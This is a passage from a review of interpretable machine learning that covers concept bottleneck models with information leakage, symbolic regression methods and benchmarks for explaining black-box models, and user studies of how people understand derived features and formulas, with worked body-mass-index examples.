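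*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues for accepting some leakage because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. One experiment used only 22 bird concepts and added a side channel of 500 unnamed units. Training also penalized wrong answers given after all 22 concepts had been set to their true values, so that human corrections would still work. This model was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two models detected the concepts about equally well and, on average, shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species.

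That overlap shows the named concepts still matter, but 500 small weights can have a large combined effect. The side channel must have made the difference on at least a quarter of the photographs, because the other model got those wrong. A rule about the 22 concepts would leave these predictions largely unexplained. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but replies that a model without leakage explains no more and is much less accurate. That is a good reason to use the model, but it doesn't justify presenting its rules as complete.

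*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with a written caption, from which a text classifier predicts the class. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the researchers chose that concept from the correct class, so the test measured how well the classifier responds to helpful information.

### Explaining a network that already exists

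These are all new models built with a bottleneck inside, so their rules don't explain a black box that a bank or hospital already uses. Explaining that black box requires detecting concepts in its existing units. Koh and colleagues tried this by predicting each bird concept from a weighted sum of an ordinary network's units. They got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, compared with about 3% for bottleneck models, perhaps because the ordinary network could do its task without some of the concepts. A logic explained network can then serve as a surrogate by learning to reproduce the black box's predictions from the detected concepts.

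Another approach derives the concepts from the network's own activations. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses matrix factorization, as Ramon and colleagues did for Facebook pages, to rewrite a layer's activations as a mixture of a few components. It adds a penalty if the rewritten activations change the network's predictions. On images that the network had classified correctly, an earlier method without this penalty preserved only 40% of the correct answers for the class "train", while FACE preserved all of them in every class tested. A person still has to name the components.

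## When can an equation take the place of the model?

So far, the derived features have been part of a rule, a layer of logic gates or a sum of points. The formula weight / height², for example, is part of the literal "weight / height² ≥ 30", but it can be the entire model when the output is a number rather than a class. Researchers use symbolic regression, which searches for such formulas, to model data directly and to produce surrogates for black boxes.

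### How the search works

A program stores a formula as a tree. For body mass index, the top of the tree is a division sign. Its left branch is "weight", and its right branch is a multiplication sign with "height" on both branches. The usual measure of a formula's length is the number of nodes in its tree, which is five here.

Most programs that search for equations imitate evolution. Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, describe the usual procedure. It starts with random formulas, keeps the best ones and makes new ones from them. Mutation replaces a random part of a formula with a new one, and recombination swaps parts between two formulas. Many programs also readjust the constants after each change, and Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, found that most of the best programs do so.

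Suppose a table gives the weight, height and body mass index of five people, and the program has to find the formula for the index.

| Person | Weight (kg) | Height (m) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.60 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 1.60 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 70 | 1.70 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 60 | 1.80 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.80 | 30.9 |

A lucky search might go like this. The error is the root mean square, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake.

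| Step | Formula | Nodes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 24.9 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Random start | 0.34 × weight | 3 | 2.7 |
| Mutation: "weight" becomes "weight / height" | 0.59 × weight / height | 5 | 1.4 |
| Recombination: "height" becomes "height × height", from another formula | 1.00 × weight / (height × height) | 7 | 0 |
| Simplification | weight / (height × height) | 5 | 0 |

The constant rises from 0.34 to 0.59 to 1.00 because the program refits it after every step. In a real search, most changes make a formula worse, and the program discards those versions.

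The program must also weigh error against length, for example by adding a penalty to the error for each node. With a penalty of 1, the formulas with one, three and five nodes score 6.4, 5.7 and 5.0, so the correct formula has the lowest score and is chosen. With a penalty of 2, they score 7.4, 8.7 and 10.0, and the program would choose the constant 24.9. Because the choice depends on the penalty, many programs return the best formula at each length, a list called a Pareto front, and let the user choose. Here the list contains the constant, 0.34 × weight, and the correct formula. It leaves out 0.59 × weight / height, which also has five nodes but a larger error than the correct formula.

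With real measurements the error never reaches zero, and longer formulas keep reducing it slightly by fitting the noise. Formulas also grow in ways that don't change their output. Adding "height − height" to the correct formula, for example, makes it four nodes longer. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) lists needless growth and hard-to-fit constants among the field's long-standing problems. As a partial remedy, the thesis proposes having the program detect parts of formulas that give nearly the same outputs and use the simplest one.

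### Equations fitted to a black box

Running the same search on a black box's outputs, instead of on measured values, produces a surrogate. In 2019 Alaa and van der Schaar proposed a different kind of search, whose results they called symbolic metamodels. Their search uses Meijer G-functions, a large family of one-variable functions that includes powers, exponentials, logarithms and sines. A few whole numbers and a list of adjustable constants specify each function. One of the simplest is xᵇe⁻ˣ, which equals e⁻ˣ when the adjustable constant b is 0 and x·e⁻ˣ when b is 1. Because b can also take any value in between, gradient descent can move continuously from one familiar function to another, whereas a search over trees has to move in discrete steps.

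A symbolic metamodel adds up one such function for each input and one for the product of each pair of inputs. With ten inputs, that makes 55 terms (Crabbe, Zame and colleagues, 2020, *Learning outside the Black-Box*). Each function's whole numbers must also be fixed in advance. Crabbe and colleagues identify five settings that cover most familiar functions, but trying every combination across 55 terms would take 5⁵⁵, or about 3 × 10³⁸, separate fits. The form is also too restrictive to express body mass index exactly, because the only term that combines weight and height depends on their product, while the index divides by height.

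Crabbe and colleagues' method, symbolic pursuit, builds the formula one term at a time. Each term has the form g(v·x), where v·x is a weighted sum of the inputs and g is a Meijer G-function. The program fits the first term to the black box as closely as possible, then fits each new term to the remaining error until that error is small enough. After adding a term, it readjusts the earlier ones. Because it fits only one new function at a time, it can try all five settings for each.

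They tested it on two kinds of black box, a neural network and a support vector machine (an older type of model that also learns curved relationships). They trained each on five public datasets, with five random splits of the data. The measure is R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset and black box | Formula's match to black box | Black box's match to data | Formula's match to data | Terms in the five runs |
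|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, network | 0.964 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| Yacht drag, network | 0.978 | 0.426 | 0.413 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Boston house prices, network | 0.952 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Building energy, network | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Concrete strength, network | 0.988 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Wine quality, support vector | 0.904 | 0.331 | 0.301 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
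| Yacht drag, support vector | 0.973 | 0.555 | 0.547 | 3, 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| Boston house prices, support vector | 0.984 | 0.740 | 0.724 | 3, 3, 2, 1, 2 |
| Building energy, support vector | 0.985 | 0.928 | 0.913 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Concrete strength, support vector | 0.971 | 0.676 | 0.623 | 3, 5, 3, 1, 5 |

In nine of the ten cases, the formula is almost as accurate as the black box. Someone who only wanted predictions could have used the formula instead, and its fidelity to the black box would no longer matter. But several of these black boxes were poor models. The wine network, trained with a software library's default settings, explained only 18% of the variation in quality. A network that has learned so little may well be close to a plain weighted sum, which would make it easy to imitate.

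An equation with few terms can also be complicated. The wine data has 11 columns, so a single term contains 11 weights as well as the constants inside g. The method produces continuous functions, so Crabbe and colleagues warn that it may not suit tree ensembles, whose outputs change in jumps.

Symbolic pursuit can represent x₁x₂ with three terms, since x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²) / 2. For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, this gives (1.21 − 0.36 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.30. Abroshan and colleagues object that the method cannot represent such a simple formula, but that is true only of a single term. The main problem is that a reader would have to notice that the three terms add up to a product.

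Their stronger objection is to the Meijer G-functions themselves. Most settings of the constants give a function with no familiar name, and nothing steers gradient descent towards the few that have one. They use five familiar kinds of function instead: cubics, exponentials, sines, logarithms and simple fractions. An evolutionary algorithm searches for ways to combine them, and gradient descent fits the constants. On the yacht network, this method matched the black box slightly better than symbolic pursuit (0.993 against 0.978) and took 45 minutes instead of 215.

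### What a formula allows that a rule set does not

A rule set gives the same answer everywhere inside a rectangle and then jumps. A formula also has slopes. For a person who weighs 86.7 kg and is 1.70 m tall, the body mass index is 30, and its slopes are

1 / height² = 0.346 for each kilogram
−2 × weight / height³ = −35.3 for each metre, or −0.353 for each centimetre.

At this point, an extra kilogram and an extra centimetre nearly cancel out. Algebra also gives exact counterfactuals without needing artificial neighbours like those LORE generates. For example, the index falls below 30 when weight falls below 30 × 1.70² = 86.7 kg.

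The slopes give a simpler formula that holds near this person, called a first-order Taylor expansion:

index ≈ 30 + 0.346 × (weight − 86.7) − 35.3 × (height − 1.70).

For someone of 90 kg and 1.71 m, the first-order expansion gives a body mass index of 30.79, and the true index is 30.78. For someone of 60 kg and 1.50 m, it gives 27.8 instead of 26.7, because the slopes change with distance from the point of expansion. A second-order expansion adds terms for these changes, including −0.407 × (weight − 86.7) × (height − 1.70). This term describes an interaction in which an extra kilogram raises the index less in a taller person.

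Crabbe and colleagues did this for one wine, using a formula with two terms that they could not write with familiar functions. The first-order expansion gave the largest weights to alcohol, sulphates and pH. LIME, an earlier method that fits a weighted sum to a black box around a single case, also picked out those three, along with two measures of sulphur dioxide that the expansion ranked low. In the second-order expansion, the square of the first weighted sum had a coefficient of 0.0623 and the square of the second only −0.0002. The interactions, which LIME's weighted sum cannot show, therefore came almost entirely from the first sum, in which acidity interacted with density, sulphates and alcohol.

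But these slopes belong to the formula, and a formula can closely match a black box's outputs and still have the wrong slopes. For example, x and x + 0.01 × sin(100x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between 0 and 2.

### Finding the formula behind a classifier

A classifier's answer often depends on whether some unstated quantity passes a threshold. A network trained to detect obesity from weight and height may have learned something equivalent to "weight / height² ≥ 30", but it outputs probabilities, not body mass indexes. Ordinary symbolic regression on those outputs would have to find both the formula for the index and the function that converts it into a probability.

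Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, avoids the second problem by using only the direction of the network's gradient, which is the list of its slopes for all the inputs. Let g be the unknown formula and f the network's output before the final sigmoid. Suppose f depends on the inputs only through g, so that f is a rescaled version of g, and call the rescaling φ. If φ always increases, then

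f(x) = φ(g(x))
∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) × ∇g(x)
∇f(x) / |∇f(x)| = ∇g(x) / |∇g(x)|.

The second line follows from the chain rule. At each point φ′ is a positive number, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction, and dividing by the length cancels it. If φ were decreasing, the normalized gradient would point in the opposite direction.

For the person of 86.7 kg and 1.70 m, the gradient of the index is (0.346, −35.3). If the network had learned (index / 10)³, its gradient would be 2.7 times as long, (0.934, −95.3). In both gradients the second number is −102 times the first, as in the halfspace literal "weight − 102 × height ≥ −86.7", which describes the boundary near this height. At other points the ratio is −2 × weight / height, and every smooth formula with that ratio everywhere is a rescaled version of the index.

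Wetzel's program computes these directions at the training points, except those where the network is almost certain. It then uses a modified version of PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, to find a short formula whose gradient points the same way. This doesn't recover the threshold, because adding a constant to a formula doesn't change its gradient. But the threshold is just one number that splits the formula's values into "yes" and "no", so it is easy to find afterward.

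Six of the experiments used networks trained on 10,000 points labelled by a known condition.

| Condition for "yes" | Recovered formula |
|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | 0.712x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after rescaling |
| x₁ × exp(−0.5(x₂² + x₃²)) > 0.2 | x₁ × exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
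| x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

Wetzel prints the second formula with a minus sign, but the calculation that follows only works with a plus. Dividing that formula by 0.712 and squaring gives roughly x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which looks much like the right answer. It is only an approximation, because the boundary of a weighted sum is a straight line and the true boundary curves slightly.

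The last result looks more like a success, though Wetzel treats it as a failure to learn the division. If a and b are positive, "a / b > 1" and "a − b > 0" are the same condition, by the step that earlier turned a ratio of two columns into a halfspace literal. The network was trained to match only the labels, which are the same for both, so it could just as well have learned the subtraction. The labels determine the boundary but only partly constrain what the network computes away from it.

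In the seventh experiment, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were either both above 1, which was labeled "yes", or both below 1, which was labeled "no", so either product was enough to predict the label. A formula fitted directly to the labels used x₁x₂ alone, but the gradients showed that the network used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Wetzel concludes that replicating a network's output is not the same as interpreting it. The experiment doesn't test a surrogate, because the formula was fitted to the labels, not to the network's output. But the network's yes-or-no answers on these points wouldn't have shown which formula it used either.

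The method needs access to gradients, and it doesn't work if the formula has only one input, because every gradient then lies along the same line. Wetzel notes that the method applies equally to hidden units, so it could give meaning to a hidden predicate such as "unit 17 > 0.6".

Once the formula is known, ordinary rules can use it. In *Symbolic vs Black-Box Explanations*, Sepioło and Ligęza (2025) used an evolutionary search to find d = b² − 4ac, the quantity that determines how many real solutions a quadratic equation has. A second search then produced the rule "two solutions if d > 0, one if d = 0, otherwise none". This was easier than Wetzel's problem because their data listed the value of d for each equation. For the iris data, they chose the product of petal length and petal width themselves. Two thresholds on this product, at 2 and 8, separated the three species with about 95% accuracy.

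### Is a formula a white box?

Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, place symbolic regression between white and black boxes, although researchers often call its models interpretable because anyone can read an equation. They note that any white box can become a black one, as a linear model does when it has too many features. They also complain that the field usually measures interpretability by formula length alone.

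Length misses a lot. Abroshan and colleagues gave their method the function exp(−3x₀ + x₁), and it returned

0.854 × exp(−2.438 × sin(1.371x₀ − 0.0318) + 0.684x₁ / (0.016x₁² + 0.204x₁ + 0.426)).

The paper says that the method identified the right functional form. The method did find the exponential, but in the exponent it replaced −3x₀ with a sine and x₁ with a fraction. Where x₀ and x₁ are both 0.5, the correct value is 0.368 and the formula gives 0.369. Where x₀ is 3 and x₁ is 0, the correct value is 0.0001 and the formula gives 6.1, because the sine rises again while −3x₀ keeps falling. A reader who trusted the sine would conclude that the black box's output repeats as x₀ increases.

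For the same problem, symbolic pursuit produced a Meijer G-function with five fitted constants, for which Abroshan and colleagues could find no closed form. Crabbe and colleagues admit that their formulas frequently involve unfamiliar functions, but argue that readers can still understand them by expanding the formula around a case. That is a fair defence of the formulas' usefulness, but the reader then understands the expansion, which is a local explanation like LIME's and has to be recomputed for the next case.

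Even a short formula can be a poor description of the world. Aldeia and colleagues tested 25 methods on data from well-known physical laws, including Kepler's law that a planet's year grows with its distance from the sun raised to the power 1.5. The formula they list for Kepler's data is

1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

where a is the distance, and both columns are standardized (shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Its R² is 1.00. But tanh is an S-shaped function that never exceeds 1, so the formula never exceeds 2.76. If the six rows are the six planets that Kepler knew, this means that no planet can have a year longer than about 37 Earth years. Neptune's lasts 165. The data could hardly have ruled this out, because the benchmark trains on three-quarters of the rows, and a formula with four constants can pass close to four or five points in many ways.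 The formula listed for Newton's law of gravitation has an R² of 0.90 and leaves out the distance between the two masses.

More data does not always show which of two formulas is correct. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100 these are 10,000 and 10,004.6, so a measurement error of 0.1% hides the difference, although the extra term could be scientifically important. If two formulas of similar length fit equally well but describe different mechanisms, a reader can follow every step of either calculation but cannot trust either formula as an account of what produced the data.

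Whether an equation is meaningful also depends on what the reader knows. Wetzel gives the example of the de Broglie wavelength, λ = h / p, which is one of the shortest equations in physics but means nothing to someone who has not learned that moving matter has a wavelength. Finding out whether an equation is meaningful to readers therefore requires experiments with them, not just a count of its nodes.

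### How often the search finds the right formula

A good fit is weak evidence, so recent benchmarks also check whether a program recovers a formula that the testers already know. Aldeia and colleagues updated SRBench, the field's best-known benchmark, and ran every method 30 times on each of 24 datasets. No method was best overall, and only one recovered any of the physical laws. It found the relation between a pulsating star's brightness and the logarithm of its period. For the other laws, the programs found formulas that were either longer than the true law and fit better, or shorter and fit worse. In the noisiest datasets, a formula that fits better than the true law has usually fitted the noise.

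A larger comparison from September 2026 shows the same gap. In *SymbolicArena*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 664 problems with known formulas and chose 50 that represent the rest well. They ran each of 15 methods three times on each chosen problem, with three hours per run. All scores run from 0 to 100. The two fit scores use a logarithmic scale, on which a method that always predicts the average gets 14. The stability score measures how closely the three runs agree.

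| Method | Type of search | Fit, same range | Fit, new range | Formula | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | structured | 77.9 | 73.4 | 42.2 | 23.3 |
| PySR | evolutionary | 70.3 | 66.3 | 44.6 | 31.0 |
| FePySR | hybrid | 59.8 | 55.5 | 48.1 | 46.5 |
| DSO | neural network | 38.6 | 34.1 | 43.2 | 31.9 |
| RAG-SR | hybrid | 48.6 | 35.5 | 20.7 | 1.4 |
| LLM-SR | language model | 42.6 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 17.7 |
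| DrSR | language model | 41.9 | 32.8 | 39.5 | 10.9 |

iMCTS fitted the data best, and FePySR scored highest for its formulas. DSO fitted the data far worse than iMCTS, but its formulas scored slightly higher. Even FePySR's formula score of 48.1 overstates how often it found the correct formula, because a wrong formula can earn up to half credit for having the right variables, operations and shape. At most 48% of FePySR's runs ended with the correct formula, and the share was about 31% if its wrong formulas earned half the available partial credit on average.

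The stability scores matter for explanations because most methods gave noticeably different results when run again on the same data. A user who runs one of them once therefore sees only one of several possible formulas. The formulas also varied in length, and RAG-SR's were typically about nine times as long as the correct ones, which makes it hard to call them a "white box."

### Searches that use a language model

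A language model can propose formulas from the names of the variables, much as it proposes features for a table. LLM-SR has the language model write each formula as a short Python program with adjustable constants, fits the constants to the data, and puts the best programs in later prompts. LaSR combines PySR with a language model. The language model summarizes in words what the successful formulas have in common, and LaSR uses the summaries to guide the search.

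These methods may recall a known formula instead of discovering it from the data. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that a small language model reached the right formula for many textbook physics problems within a few attempts, which suggests recall. The benchmark therefore uses 239 less familiar problems. Of these, 111 rearrange a known equation to solve for a different variable. The body mass index formula, for example, would become height = √(weight / index). The other 128 add an invented but plausible term to a known equation from chemistry, biology, physics or materials science.

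On the rearranged equations, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini found the right form, apart from the values of the constants, 31.5% of the time. The same language model was right 7.2% of the time without any data, so some of the rearranged equations were still recognizable. Again, a good fit did not guarantee a correct formula. LaSR's equations were within 10% of the correct value at every test point on half of the problems, more often than LLM-SR's, but had the right form on only 6.3%.

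Shojaee and colleagues report a best result of 28.1% on the invented equations, but this is LaSR's score in materials science alone. Their figures imply a score of about 14% for LLM-SR across all four sciences, and less for LaSR. All three language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Later work, such as *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), still uses the benchmark.

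### Formulas for the parts of a network

Searching over whole formulas becomes impractical when there are many inputs, so some researchers fit separate formulas to the parts of a network, which is called symbolic distillation. Cranmer and colleagues did this in 2020 with networks that predict how bodies move. One part of such a network computes the effect of one body on another, and it has few enough inputs that a search can find a formula for it. That formula may be a law of force.

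Wetzel suggests a similar division for networks that predict a number. Suppose the network has learned the function a / (exp(b·x₁ + c·sin(d·x₂)) + 1). The gradient method can first find the inner quantity z = x₁ + (c/b)·sin(d·x₂), because the output is a rescaled version of it. An ordinary search then has to find the output as a function of z alone.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have this kind of division built in. They take their name from a theorem that any continuous function of several inputs can be written with addition and functions of one variable. Body mass index is an easy case:

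weight / height² = exp(log(weight) − 2 × log(height)).

Each connection in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network applies a learned curve to its input, rather than multiplying it by a weight as in an ordinary network. Training penalizes unnecessary connections, and symbolic regression can then replace each remaining curve with a formula. Three curves would be enough for body mass index, one for the logarithm of weight, one for the logarithm of height and one for the exponential. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that such a network can recover only formulas that fit the layout its designer chose.

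Matching one curve at a time is much easier than searching for a whole formula, but different formulas can fit a short curve almost equally well. For heights between 1.50 and 2.00 m, a straight line can replace −2 × log(height) while changing the index by only about 1%. A program designed to favor short formulas might well return the line. The resulting equation would work for nearly all adults, but it would give an index about 22% too low for a child 1.00 m tall.

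## Can people use rules built on derived features?

A derived feature can shorten a rule set, but the reader also has to learn what the feature means. Counting rules or nodes can't show which effect is larger, so researchers have timed people as they used rules, tested them on formulas and asked them which rules they believe.

### What a new definition costs

The most relevant experiments are in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. Participants read decision sets about which meals a fictional alien likes or which medicines it needs. The alien setting kept them from relying on what they already knew about food or medicine. The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand so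 that they could change one property at a time.

Participants answered three kinds of question. In simulation questions, they used the rules to choose a meal or medicine. In verification questions, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In counterfactual questions, one fact about the alien changed, and they decided whether the recommendation's success would change too.

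Two of the six experiments tested newly defined concepts, which is another name for derived features. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by the same group, gives the example of a concept called "windy", which applies if the alien is "checking the news or coughing". It compares such concepts to named units in a neural network. The rules can either name the concept or write out its definition, as in this invented example.

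| Version | Rules |
|---|---|
| Named | If checking the news OR coughing, then windy. If windy AND weekend, then vegetables. |
| Written out | If (checking the news OR coughing) AND weekend, then vegetables. |

The next table shows how each change affected the time that participants took to give a correct answer.

| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
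| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| Conditions repeated one more time | +1.9 | +0.9 |

The effect of repetition could be due to chance. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one setting after correction for the number of tests. The paper's text identifies this setting as meals, but the probabilities in its table match medicines, so the paper probably swapped the two.

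Adding a new concept placed five or six times as much burden on participants as adding a new line. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply.

Lage and colleagues expected names to save time, but they slowed people down. Each named concept added a line to the explanation, and there were three concepts on average. At about a second per line, the added lines explain only about three of the 8 to 13 extra seconds. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions make an explanation harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the effect. Each named concept also appeared only twice in the rules, and a name that replaced a long condition in 50 rules might well save time.

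None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people seem to have dealt with harder explanations by taking longer. The odds of a correct answer were about 20% lower when concepts were written out instead of named, but this difference could be due to chance.

These two results are directly relevant to rules with learned features, because most of the newer methods produce a short rule and a separate list of definitions. People can evidently use explanations in that format, but it slows them down. Ten extra seconds hardly matter to an applicant who reads one loan refusal, but they add up for a nurse who applies the same rules to every patient.

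At these rates, a definition must remove about six lines to make up for the time it takes to learn. The symptom count for depression replaces 105 rules with two, so it would save far more time than it takes to learn. R2N's weighted sums for the Magic telescope data might not save time overall. They remove 21 rules compared with RIPPER, which saves about 25 seconds, but a reader who had to learn all ten sums would need about 60 seconds. This is a rough estimate, since the experiments tested at most ten lines and five concepts, and a weighted sum is surely harder to learn than "checking the news or coughing".

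People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and they made more mistakes. Rejected applicants usually want to know what they would have to change, which is a counterfactual question. This is a reason to state the answer, as LORE does, instead of leaving people to derive it from the rules.

Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of the 900 participants and excluded nearly all the others for failing the practice questions. Many of those excluded were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too hard, so the general public might be slower and less accurate than the participants analysed.

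### Features the reader already knows

The concepts in these experiments were also unusually unhelpful. "Windy" doesn't ordinarily mean "checking the news or coughing", so participants had to learn that definition and ignore the word's usual meaning. A doctor, by contrast, would already know what "body mass index ≥ 30" means.

Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The idea goes back to George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, where an item can be a whole familiar group. The grouping helps only readers who have heard of the three agencies. Similarly, a doctor can treat weight / height² as a single item, while someone who has never seen it has to work through a small calculation.

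There is some evidence that how well people use a derived feature depends on whether it is familiar. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Schmid and others found that intermediate predicates, such as "parent" in the definition of "grandparent", sometimes helped people work out a logic program's answers faster if they could recognise what the predicates meant. But the two experiments used different tasks, so comparing them cannot settle the question. A direct test would give the same rules to people who already know the derived feature and to people who don't.

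*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* describes another study that points the same way. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare pairs of models. The students found larger models easier to understand when the data was about labour, a subject they knew something about, but preferred smaller models when it was about fitting contact lenses, which they knew little about. However, the students only gave their opinions and did not have to use the models.

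Zachary Lipton argued in 2016, on theoretical grounds, that a linear model with heavily engineered features can be harder to understand than its simple form suggests. He distinguished simulatability, where a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time, from decomposability, where each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. People call linear models interpretable because they can read each weight as the strength of a link between an input and the output, but this requires them to understand the input. Lipton concluded that a neural network that works on raw inputs has an advantage in this respect. His argument also applies to rules, since a reader who can't interpret a literal can't interpret a rule that contains it.

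Zytek and colleagues reached a similar view from their work with professionals. They break "interpretable" down into several properties that different users may need. For example, a feature can have a name in ordinary words, measure something users already think about, or be simple enough to recompute from the raw data. Here is how some of the features from earlier examples compare.

| Feature | Ordinary name? | Familiar quantity? | Can a reader recompute it? |
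|---|---|---|---|
| loan / income | yes | yes | yes |
| body mass index | yes | to doctors and many patients | yes |
| 0.3 × age + 0.7 × blood pressure | no | no | yes |
| share of likes in group 1 | once someone names the group | partly | yes, with the list of pages |
| "black wings" score | yes | yes | no |
| unit 17 | no | no | no |

People do not always understand the derived features they can check. Anyone with a calculator can check the sum of age and blood pressure without understanding what it measures. With a learned feature labelled "black wings", the reader understands the label but can't reproduce the network's score, and may not notice when that score depends on something other than black wings.

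A user may also want to know why a feature would matter. *On Cognitive Preferences* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim) describes rules that predict whether a city has a high quality of life. People gave high ratings to "host city of the Olympic Summer Games" and low ratings to "at least one record made there and at least 22 companies or organisations". Both conditions are easy to check, but the second seems to have little to do with quality of life. The highly rated rules were also shorter, so relevance may not be the only reason for the difference.

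The closest evidence on hidden predicates comes from the VisionLogic experiment. Seeing image regions helped people predict a model's answers for huskies and wolves, but not for foxes.

### Weighted sums

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared oblique rules with ordinary rules, binary decision trees and decision tables in a test with users. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. Participants solved problems with the different formats, and the researchers measured accuracy, response time and confidence. Tables did significantly better on all three measures, and participants also voted them the easiest to use.

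Oblique rules did worse than tables, but so did ordinary rules and trees. The result supports laying conditions out in a grid at least as much as it counts against weighted sums. Tables also work best with a few conditions that have a few values each, so a good derived feature could make a table smaller. For example, a loan table with a single column for loan / income would need only two rows.

Hayete and Bienkowska, who used decision trees to predict protein functions, provide more direct evidence against weighted sums. Lage and colleagues report that Hayete and Bienkowska found a preference for trees without oblique splits, which are splits on weighted sums of features. However, a preference doesn't show how well people can use either kind of tree.

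A memory test gives some idea of why weighted sums are unpopular. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), 20 participants saw each of 25 formulas for ten seconds and then wrote it down from memory. They also rated how hard each formula was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). A formula's size is the number of variables, constants and operations in it.

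| Formula | Size | Correct, out of 20 | Median difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(t) + log(u) | 5 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 0.2t + uy | 7 | 20 | 0.25 |
| log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | 11 | 12 | 0.38 |
| tx/u − (y − z)/x | 11 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x | 19 | 1 | 0.75 |

Only one person could reproduce the weighted sum of five variables, although it uses only multiplication and addition. Its weights follow no pattern, so the reader has to remember each one separately. A pattern makes a formula much easier to remember. Of the two formulas of size 11, six times as many people remembered the one that repeats "log". All the formulas up to size 7 had a difficulty of 0.3 or less, and body mass index would fall well within that range.

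A loan officer who forgets a formula may still be able to use it, because the rule is normally on the screen. But people also need to remember a rule to compare it with other rules, or to notice that it conflicts with what they know. R2N's sums for the Magic data can have ten weights, twice as many as the sum that nearly everyone forgot.

### Which formulas people can follow

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) let people look at the formula while they answered questions about it. They generated 1,000 random formulas and asked multiple-choice questions about them in an online survey. Some questions tested simulatability by asking participants to estimate a formula's value, such as that of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is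 −41. Others tested decomposability by asking how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined.

The survey received 334 responses with eight answers each, or 2,672 in total. Virgolin and colleagues grouped the answers by the structure of the formula, leaving 73 groups with at least ten answers each. They scored each group by multiplying the share of correct answers by the participants' average confidence. Finally, they fitted a linear model to predict the score as a percentage:

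score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × functions − 4.5 × nestings.

"Functions" here means operations other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as sines and square roots. "Nestings" is the number of places where one function is directly inside another. These are the scores for four formulas.

| Formula | Size | Operations | Functions | Nestings | Predicted score |
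|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight / (height × height) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
| 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x | 19 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 70.8 |
| sin(x) + cos(y) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 69.8 |
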